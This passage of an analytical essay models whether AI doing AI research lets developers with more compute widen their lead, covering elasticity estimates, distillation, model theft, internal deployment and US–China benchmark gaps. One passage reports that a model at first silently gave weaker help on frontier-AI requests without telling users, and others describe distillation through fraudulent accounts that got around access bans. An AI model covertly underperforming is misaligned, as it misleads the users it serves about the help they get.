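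The second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because a different input becomes cheaper in each. One version uses the price of a calculation, which fell steeply over the decade relative to a researcher's salary. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute over that period, so they appear to have been substituting towards the cheaper input. The other version uses the price of an experiment near the size of a frontier model, which rose relative to a salary because those models grew so quickly. By that measure, the same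 companies appear to have shifted their budgets towards the input that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they cannot manage without it.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the estimate, which instead fell sharply. They also say all their checks gave similar results, which slightly overstates the agreement. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first version gave an estimate of 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, with a standard error of 0.10.

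The data are also weak. The staff counts include people who do no research, and many of the salaries come from job postings and similar sources. The biggest problem is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu set at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a single press report about OpenAI. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that research compute is closer to nine times training compute, if training means only the final runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could invalidate the second estimate, because assuming a fixed ratio holds constant the number of frontier experiments, one of the two inputs under study.

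Later evidence has not settled the matter, and Chan and colleagues call it mixed. They think a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to training runs, but say nobody knows whether they must. Tadepalli found a self-sustaining loop in 49% of simulated draws, but this doesn't help answer the question because his model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments.

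### Can AI researchers get around the bottleneck?

Epoch AI had argued from estimates for other industries. In American manufacturing, the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7, which Epoch AI thought low enough to make a software explosion fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson reports that estimates for the wider economy correspond to maximum speeds of between 2 and 100 times today's. (He treats research effort and research speed as the same thing. With λ at 0.5, a ceiling of 32 on effort would mean research less than six times as fast.)

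He has several reasons to doubt that these numbers apply to a software explosion. Economists usually estimate them where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but a software explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because industries invent methods that suit their new mix of inputs. That might take a factory decades, but fast-thinking AI might reorganise research in days or weeks.

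The economic estimates also count workers without accounting for differences in ability. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a washing machine factory seems unlikely to gain as much from more capable staff.

His most interesting reply is that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so both inputs would grow during a software explosion. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near frontier scale matter. Their number depends on a company's research compute divided by the size of its largest training run, and better algorithms do not change that ratio.

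Davidson thinks this argument implies a slowdown that did not happen. Over the previous ten years, training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the experiments leading laboratories call small have grown. A test on dozens or hundreds of Nvidia's H100 chips is small next to the training run for GPT-4, but huge by the standards of a few years earlier. Tests of this size may be enough to find the ideas that work at scale, which would explain why progress continued and why a company with few chips would struggle to keep up.

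Davidson relies most on his sense of what an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could do. They could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early, improve every part of the software and perhaps find approaches that need little testing. He thinks it is implausible that the maximum speed is below 10 times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. In his version of the formula, this puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

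Within that range, Forethought expects bottlenecks to make little difference until late in the process. That is a bit optimistic. A thousand times the labour multiplies research effort by 32 if σ is 1 but by only 10 if σ is 0.83, and a threefold difference matters a lot in a race. Davidson himself gave only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

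A mild bottleneck could also end the loop's acceleration much earlier than the ceiling suggests. With σ at 0.83, the weight of AI labour falls from a half to 0.39 once labour has grown tenfold, and to 0.2 after a thousandfold increase. Progress accelerates only while that weight times r exceeds 1, so with a starting weight of a half, r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate at all.

### Why a bottleneck makes chips count for more

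A bottleneck weakens the feedback for both sides. This lowers the limit on the gap between them, but it also removes most of the ways a follower could make up for having fewer chips.

The follower could try to match the leader's research effort by increasing only its AI labour, for example by writing more efficient software for running its models or by getting a better model. The table shows how many times it would have to multiply its AI labour if the leader's research effort stayed constant, again with equal starting weights.

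| Elasticity (σ) | Against 3.5 times the compute | Against 9 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 81 |
| 0.83 | 19 | about 500 |
| 0.7 | 63 | impossible |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible |

With an elasticity of 0.7, even an infinite supply of brilliant AI or human researchers could not bring the follower level with a leader that had nine times the compute, because both count as labour in this formula. The follower would need more chips, or results from experiments that someone else has already run.

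The bottleneck also increases the speed advantage from a compute lead before AI does much of the research. In the example of two companies with equally good human staffs, having 3.5 times the chips made the leader 1.4 times as fast. If experiments were the only constraint, the same chips would make it 1.9 times as fast from the start.

The kind of lead that a fixed compute ratio produces therefore depends on whether there is a bottleneck. If there isn't, the gap may become enormous, though better software can offset part of the hardware disadvantage. A bottleneck keeps the gap much smaller but makes it harder to close without more chips.

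### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted the design changes in several families of language models into two groups: compute-independent improvements, which help models of every size, and compute-dependent ones, which become valuable in large models but do little for small ones or even harm them.

The team then tested some of these changes on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the full size. For each change, they calculated how much more compute the model would have needed to predict text equally well without it. Three compute-independent improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, did not reduce training compute at this size. The team used earlier research to estimate that the Transformer reduces the compute needed by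 a factor of 10 to 50 or more at large scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to compute-dependent advances.

The 99% figure is less reliable than it sounds. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and some of its derivatives, so the figure mostly reflects one invention. The team experimented on only one small model and relied on published work for evidence about large ones. They also left out everything developers do after the main stage of training.

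*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the Transformer's advantage is largest when training compute is high. Epoch AI thinks the need for compute partly explains why so many notable innovations, including modern language models built on the Transformer and the first reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. But those companies could also pay for the best researchers, so we can't tell from their record how much was due to compute and how much to talent.

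Thinking of an idea, finding out that it works and benefiting from it can take different amounts of compute. Researchers introduced multi-query attention in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where its benefits weren't obvious. It became important as models grew. A lab with less compute could have thought of it as easily as the leader, but the leader would have been better placed to notice its value.

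DeepSeek is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 31 million on more powerful chips. Several of the improvements that made this possible work best at scale, but DeepSeek had enough compute to find and use them, so the leader's advantage here is one of degree.

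The leader can gain more than its rival from the same idea if the idea works better in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10²⁵. If the benefit grew smoothly between those sizes, a developer with training runs 3.5 times as large as its rival's would gain about 15% more from the method, and one with runs nine times as large would gain about 28% more. One such idea would widen the gap only slightly, although a long series of them would add up. The follower would also get the larger benefit once its own training runs reached the leader's present size.

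Scale-dependent ideas also inflate estimates of r, because training runs would not keep growing if AI were improving software on fixed hardware. Davidson thinks the error is small. He guesses that companies compare new algorithms with ones only a few months old, and training runs grow little in that time.

Davidson's illustration, which also uses made-up numbers, shows why even a small error could matter. A company's training runs triple in size over a year, and its algorithms seem to become about 3.3 times as efficient. Measured at the old size, they become 2.5 times as efficient. Correcting for this would lower r by about a quarter, enough to bring Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 down to about 0.8. Measuring every few months should shrink the correction.

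### If experiments were the only input

The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the extreme case of this bottleneck, in which software progress depends only on experiment compute, not on labour. This assumption rules out a software explosion. After a short adjustment period, software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of experiment compute. The time horizon of AI, meaning the length of tasks it can complete, grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

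One test of part of the model compared large and small versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of models with public weights. Within each family, the algorithms are the same and only the compute differs. A straight line on logarithmic scales, with one slope for both families, explained about 91% of the remaining variation in time horizons. This supports the assumed link between training compute and ability, but it does not test the contested claim that experiments alone drive better software.

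If compute growth slows in line with OpenAI's own spending projections, AI in the model completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute keeps growing as before. Progress has been faster than either date implies. Time horizons doubled every seven months in the paper's data, but by spring 2026 they were doubling about every four months. Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 16 hours then, so at that pace AI would reach a month of work around the middle of 2027.

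In a model where experiments are the only input, progress can speed up like this only if compute starts growing faster. OpenAI committed to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is no faster than its earlier growth of about 3.7-fold a year. METR also ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, though it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. This is some evidence that labour, including AI labour, matters too. Whitfill and colleagues include a version with human labour in an appendix.

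In their model, if two developers share no knowledge and expand their compute at the same rate, each one's software efficiency eventually grows in step with its experiments. The gap between them settles at k^(1 + r), the same limit as before, which is about 12 for a compute ratio of 3.5 and r equal to 1. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that the adjustment has a half-life of months, because compute is growing so quickly.

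If the ratio has been steady for a few years, extra experiments have already widened the gap about as far as they can on their own. Any further widening at the same ratio would have to come from something else, such as AI labour or a change in how much the follower learns from the leader.

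## Can the follower copy, rent or steal its way back?

A leader builds its discoveries into models and sells access to them, and a follower can buy that access. The analysis so far has left this out by assuming that each developer keeps its discoveries to itself. Suppose a leader's model A helps to build model B, which helps to build model C. Once C is on sale, a follower could use it to build D without paying for the research behind B and C. AI that speeds up AI research might then help the follower more than it helps the leader.

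The follower saves money this way, but it will not overtake a leader that keeps working, because the leader had C first and has more chips for building D. Suppose the leader finishes a new model every six months and releases each one two months later. If the follower needs eight months to build D with C's help, it finishes four months after the leader. Now suppose AI makes both companies twice as fast, but the leader still waits two months before each release. The follower then finishes D only three months after the leader, but that lag is now a whole generation of models, up from two thirds of one.

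The leader can also decide not to sell C. It could keep its best models for its own research and offer outsiders weaker general models, models that are good at only a few things, or finished products. It could also sell C but limit each customer's use, since running many AI researchers at once takes a lot of computing power.

### How long do leaders keep models to themselves?

Frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* reports that OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, since updated), a legal analysis, says that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have used Opus 4.6, Opus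 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before releasing them.

Companies keep some models internal for longer or release them to only a few customers. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, but the company at first gave access only to a few selected organisations. It released a model of that class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Two months after OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, the company described only limited, monitored use of the model by its own staff.

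A delay of this length sets the follower back more when progress is fast. If the leader's effective compute grows 9-fold a year, a two-month delay puts its internal models about 1.4 times ahead of the models it sells. If growth is 65-fold a year, roughly the rate that METR's figures imply for Anthropic, the same delay puts them 2 times ahead, and a seven-month delay would put them about 11 times ahead.

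Leaders may become more secretive as their models get better at research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release. One researcher predicted that companies would sell only cheaper models distilled from the best one, partly to stop rivals from distilling the best one themselves.

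But a leader that stopped selling its best model to keep it secret would lose revenue that pays for chips, and so might lose part of its compute lead, especially if another leading company kept selling. The law is less of an obstacle to secrecy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules focus mainly on systems that companies offer to outsiders.

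### Renting AI researchers

A follower that pays to use the leader's model gets AI labour without using its own chips. If it could rent as much AI labour as the leader uses, the leader's only remaining advantage would be running more experiments. For a leader with 3.5 times the compute, this would cut the advantage in research speed from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold (with half the weight on labour and λ = 0.5).

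Chinese developers cannot count on renting Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, although resellers get around the ban with networks of fraudulent accounts. Other followers can rent Claude openly, but Anthropic has begun to limit what they can do with it.

Anthropic introduced filters with Fable 5 for requests about building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that spread a training run over many chips. It wrote in the model's system card that it worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards might be weaker. At first, Fable gave less effective help with these requests without telling the user. After two days of protest from AI researchers, Anthropic made the restriction visible, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8,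 now answers them.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* infers that Anthropic was thinking mainly of rivals in China. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a company may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models, even if part of the motive is competition. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that this keeps others from catching up, because if the model really speeds up AI research, everyone without it falls further behind. I. J. Good's loop would then run at full strength only inside the company that owns the model. The effect so far is probably modest, since blocked users still get Opus 4.8 and the filters are supposed to leave most AI research alone.

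Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own chips, and a leader can't take those copies away. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been on average four months behind the best closed ones. A follower's research tools therefore need be no more than roughly four months behind the best closed models, although the leader's internal models are newer than those.

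Even a four-month lag in AI tools can make a noticeable difference. Lifland and colleagues considered a case where AI multiplied the speed of progress by 1.2 in May 2026 and by 1.7 in November. If the speed-up grew smoothly between those dates, it was about 1.35 in July. A follower whose tools are four months behind might therefore get a speed-up of 1.35 in November, when the leader gets 1.7, and less if it has too few chips to run the tools.

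Some direct evidence shows how Chinese developers use AI in their research, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. It describes researchers who use American models to write code and solve difficult problems as well as to produce training data. In one project, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o plan how several AI agents could work together on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. In both cases the follower used an American model for part of its research, so it is hard to separate renting a model from learning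 from its outputs.

### Copying ideas

Leaders now publish much less than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. They thought efficiency improvements by then spread mainly through employees who change companies.

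The AI Futures Project adds that a competitor can learn a lot by talking to a model and reading its documentation. Companies also hire each other's researchers and question them about technical secrets. A leader could restrict this with military-style security, but some of its researchers would quit if they had to live on a base without phones, which would slow the leader down too.

Sometimes the follower only needs to know that something works. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to matching it within seven months, knowing little more than the outline of its design. Its program scored about 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and probably used about half as much compute. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies produced reasoning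 models too within months.

This kind of copying has limits. A company that understands a new method on the day of its release still has to find out which details matter and train a model with it for perhaps three months. Epoch AI sees MiniMax's and Zhipu AI's heavy spending on experiments as a sign that copying has not replaced their own research. Economists find large spillovers between companies in general, but in one estimate, a firm's market value rises by only 2–3% when companies working on similar technology increase their research by 10%. That is little support for a tenfold saving in compute.

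Ideas also flow from the follower to the leader. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese developers often publish detailed technical reports with their models. Z.ai and other Chinese developers have adopted a method from DeepSeek that makes models cheaper to run, and American companies can read about it too. If the follower publishes its methods while the leader keeps its own secret, open research helps the leader.

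Researchers move between the US and China in both directions, which doesn't clearly favour the follower either. Epoch AI finds that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences between the two countries. Most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay.

### Learning from the leader's answers

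Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower get some of the leader's results without knowing its methods. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. In an early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further.

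Epoch AI weakly estimates that distillation can make a developer several times as efficient with its compute. The best-known data come from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1. (The parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model's active parameters are those it uses at each step.)

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
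| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests hard science questions. The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but loses almost two thirds of it on AIME. Its 34% on GPQA is not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that judged distillation by MATH alone would conclude that it reduces compute by several orders of magnitude, but the GPQA results suggest a severalfold reduction.

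Other evidence also points to a several-fold gain from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. But distilled models may do well on popular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and a developer still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a strong reasoning model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but does not close it.

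This kind of saving also happens only once. Suppose the gap is 27-fold and distillation makes the follower four times as efficient, cutting the gap to about 7-fold. If the leader's software progress then doubles the gap each year, it is back to 27-fold after two years. To hold its position, the follower has to distil each new model as it appears.

Anthropic's accusations from February 2026 suggest that some companies did this. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

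The three campaigns differed widely in size. If an exchange contained about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), as Lambert has suggested, MiniMax collected over 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. The distillation of R1 used about 4 billion. MiniMax therefore had plenty of data to improve a model broadly, but DeepSeek's total looks too small to explain much of its progress. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports chip controls, which is another reason to be careful with its conclusion that their advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

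Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan also thinks distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and American researchers recognise many of the Chinese innovations as genuine. Still, Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder accepted that the ban would slow the company's progress.

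The recent crackdown is a better test than these opinions. Since February, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* and other measures have made it harder to collect the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, and OpenAI has also tightened its defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another Reuters report, says that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which one anonymous source attributed partly to these safeguards. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says that it performs as well as models about three times its size. Losing access to distillation may therefore have delayed the company without stopping it.

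Followers have also switched to distilling other companies' models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, describes one company's switch, and The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese developers have made a similar one. When several leading companies have models of similar quality, a single company that protects its own does little to stop distillation, because the follower loses only the difference in quality between that company's model and the best one it can still access.

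### Stealing the model

A thief could take a model's weights (its learned parameters) or the methods that produced it. With stolen weights, the follower could run the finished model as an AI researcher without the developer's filters or usage fees. But the weights do not include the data and training procedures for the next model, so stolen methods may be more useful in the long run.

Leaders do not claim to be safe from the best attackers. Anthropic wrote in June that a sophisticated, well-funded state "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's unprotected biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. It did not think such states were prioritizing this. Anthropic was assessing the risk from biological weapons, but anyone with the weights could also use the model for AI research.

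Theft does not remove the leader's advantage in chips. If a follower with a ninth of the compute stole the leader's best model and all its methods, the gap in effective compute would fall to a factor of 9 and then start growing again. In the earlier case where αr equals 1 and the gap quadruples every year, it would reach 36 a year later. The follower would have to keep stealing everything to hold the gap at 9. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both secrets and finished weights but still remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. The scenario reflects the forecasters' judgement about how such a race would go rather than evidence from a real theft.

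### Adding a leak to the model

All these channels transfer more when the follower is further behind, like the flow of knowledge in Gan's model. One can add this to the growth equation by assuming that a share δ of the software gap closes each year through copying. Count the gap in doublings and call it G, so that G is 2 if the leader's software is four times as efficient. Then

yearly change in G = g_leader − g_follower − δ × G.

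Here g_leader is the number of times the leader's software doubles in a year, and g_follower is the number of doublings the follower would achieve by its own research. As G grows, copying removes more of it, until the gain from research and the loss from copying are equal. At that point

G = (g_leader − g_follower) ÷ δ.

In the earlier examples, the leader has 9 times the follower's compute, and its software doubles three times a year while the follower's doubles once without copying. If δ is 1 per year, the leak closes about 8% of the software gap each month, and the gap settles at (3 − 1) ÷ 1 = 2 doublings. The leader's advantage is then 4-fold in software and 36-fold in effective compute. Without the leak, the software gap would have quadrupled every year. Once the gap settles, the follower's software also doubles three times a year, and two of those doublings come from copying.

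To get the follower's lag in software, divide G by the leader's speed:

lag in years = (1 − g_follower ÷ g_leader) ÷ δ.

The part in brackets cannot be more than 1, so the lag cannot exceed 1/δ years. The reason is simple: 1/δ is the average time an improvement takes to reach the follower, and even a follower that did no research of its own would be only that far behind. In the example, the limit is 12 months and the actual lag is 8. The limit also holds if the leader keeps accelerating. (The leader's extra chips add to the lag in effective compute, but they add less and less time as progress speeds up.)

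The ratio has no such limit. The next table shows what happens when AI makes the leader's research 1.7 times as fast and copying stays at its old speed.

| Effect of AI on research | Leader's doublings a year | Follower's own doublings a year | Gap in effective compute | Software lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 36 | 8 months |
| Both 1.7 times as fast | 5.1 | 1.7 | 95 | 8 months |
| Leader 1.7, follower 1.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 134 | 9 months |
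| Leader 1.7, follower unchanged | 5.1 | 1 | 154 | 10 months |

In the second row, AI helps both sides equally and the lag does not change, yet the gap in effective compute more than doubles. In an extreme case, the leader's research becomes ten times as fast while the follower's stays at the same speed. The lag is then a little under 12 months, but the leader's software efficiency doubles 30 times in a year and ends up about 500 million times the follower's.

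The gap depends on the difference between the two research speeds, measured in doublings per year. If the leader goes from 3 to 5.1, the follower would have to go from 1 to 3.1 to keep the gap at 36. Because the follower starts from a lower speed, it needs a 3.1-fold speed-up to offset the leader's 1.7-fold speed-up.

Faster copying could have the same effect. If improvements took an average of seven months to reach the follower, as AlphaFold 2 did, δ would be about 1.7, and the first row's software gap would be 2.3-fold instead of 4-fold. An average of three months would reduce the gap to 1.4-fold, and an average of two years would raise it to 16-fold. It is hard to estimate where δ falls within that range, because the known examples of fast copying are famous successes and nobody counts the improvements that followers never discover.

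For simplicity, the equation treats the follower's own research speed as fixed, but better software changes that speed even when the follower copies it. If αr is above 1, copying speeds up the follower's research, so the table overstates the gap, while it understates the gap if αr is below 1.

### When everyone gets the same improvements

If copying were instant, the software gap would disappear, but the leader would still have nine times the follower's effective compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown described this case in 2023, before people commonly applied the argument to a race between the United States and China. They separate two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect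 is that a developer that spends as much as before gets a better model.

An improvement that lets a small developer match last year's best model therefore also lets a large developer build a better one. Abilities eventually spread to everyone, but the large developer keeps getting new ones first. So the lead may never shrink, even if followers soon match any particular model, as they did with GPT-4 and o1.

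According to Pilz and colleagues, shared progress does close the gap once better performance stops being useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has nothing more to gain there and others catch up. But in competitive fields such as financial trading, a small advantage can bring most of the reward. In a footnote, Pilz and colleagues also anticipate the feedback loop, in which large investors run more and better automated researchers than anyone else.

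### Which leaks speed up with the leader?

If the leader accelerates, a follower can keep the ratio between them steady only if copying also gets faster or the leader's progress speeds up the follower's own research. Renting out models can speed up the follower's research, because when the leader sells access to a model that is better at AI research, every customer benefits at once. But the leader decides when to sell access, what the model may work on and how much each customer can use it. Open-weight models give the follower a similar benefit after a longer delay, but the follower doesn't need the leader's permission to use them.

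Distillation can partly keep a follower from falling further behind as the leader speeds up. A finished model contains everything its developer has learned, so a follower can collect a year's progress in one campaign as easily as a month's. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours shows that collecting can be quick. But the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model before it can start, and then it has to train its own. The faster the leader works, the more progress it makes during a two-month wait.

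Imitation could also get faster if the follower's AI reconstructs methods from hints. The follower would still need experiments to check the results, and a shortage of chips limits experiments most. Renting chips abroad, as Chinese companies have done, eases that shortage, but it changes the compute ratio rather than δ. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

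Publications and staff moves are the least likely to keep up as the leader's research speeds up. Papers take months to write, and people change jobs about as often whether their company's software doubles three times a year or thirty. If AI systems make most of the discoveries, a departing employee may also know a smaller share of them. A single theft can transfer everything the leader has, but if spies succeed only once a year, the follower can still be up to a year behind, however much the leader learns in that time.

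## Has the US–China gap widened, and would that show the loop at work?

If using AI for AI research is giving American developers a growing lead, comparisons of American and Chinese models should eventually show it. So far they haven't clearly done so. On the best public index, the gap was wider in the first half of 2026 than during most of 2025, then shrank in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Estimates from November put Chinese developers six to nine months behind, about the same lag as they have had since 2023.

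### What the loop predicts

A bigger American lead would be weak evidence for the loop, since America could also pull ahead by buying more chips. If the loop is at work, American software should improve faster than Chinese software. If each country trained a model with the same amount of compute, the American one should be ahead by more each year.

Extra experiments could also make a software lead grow, even if people did all the research, but the timing would probably differ. A lead that comes from extra experiments should have been growing for years or have already levelled off. If the lead comes from AI doing research, it should start growing faster once AI helps a lot, which happened at Anthropic in late 2025, if METR is right.

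The loop should also open gaps within a country, between developers that use AI heavily in their research and those that don't. And the US–China gap should keep growing even after accounting for any change in the compute ratio.

### The gap since 2024

The longest record of the gap comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that American developers had made every leading model since 2023 and that Chinese models had trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI guessed that the capability gap had changed little because the overall compute gap had changed little. It also quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who had recently suggested that the gap might be "actually widening".

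Epoch AI has since published scores up to early August 2026. The table below, calculated from those scores, compares the best released model from each country at several dates. The lag is the time since an American model first matched or beat the best Chinese score.

| Date | Best American score | Best Chinese score | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2024 | 142.7 | 133.1 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
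| End of March 2025 | 144.6 | 139.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| End of June 2025 | 147.5 | 142.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| End of September 2025 | 150.0 | 145.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| End of December 2025 | 155.1 | 146.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| End of March 2026 | 158.6 | 149.4 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| End of June 2026 | 162.5 | 153.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| End of July 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The US–China gap jumped from 5 to almost 9 points in late 2025, just when METR thinks AI began to speed up Anthropic's research, and it stayed there for half a year. Someone who saw only the data up to June 2026 might conclude that the loop had started.

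However, most of the jump came from two American models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, released within a month of each other. The gap had also been larger for a few weeks at the end of 2024, after OpenAI released o1 but before DeepSeek released R1. A single Chinese model, Kimi K3, then reversed the change in July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, so some of its gain probably came from size rather than better software. *On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that K3's preliminary score lay exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

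The gaps are also no larger than the difference in chips would predict. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If effective compute grew 10-fold a year over that time, a 5-point gap corresponds to a difference of about 2.3-fold in effective compute, and a 9-point gap to about 4.4-fold. Parrack's ratio for a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart, 3.5, falls between these. This rough calculation suggests that American companies don't have a large lead in software, at least in the models on sale.

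Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have also stayed a fairly steady distance behind the best closed models. Epoch AI put them three months and about 7 points behind in autumn 2025. For early 2026, it found a four-month lag, which corresponds to 8 points.

### What other tests found

Government testers tend to find a larger gap than the Chinese companies' own results suggest. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and some of its tests are private, so developers can't easily train for them.

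The next evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a smaller lag. GLM-5.2 came out in June and performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both released that spring.

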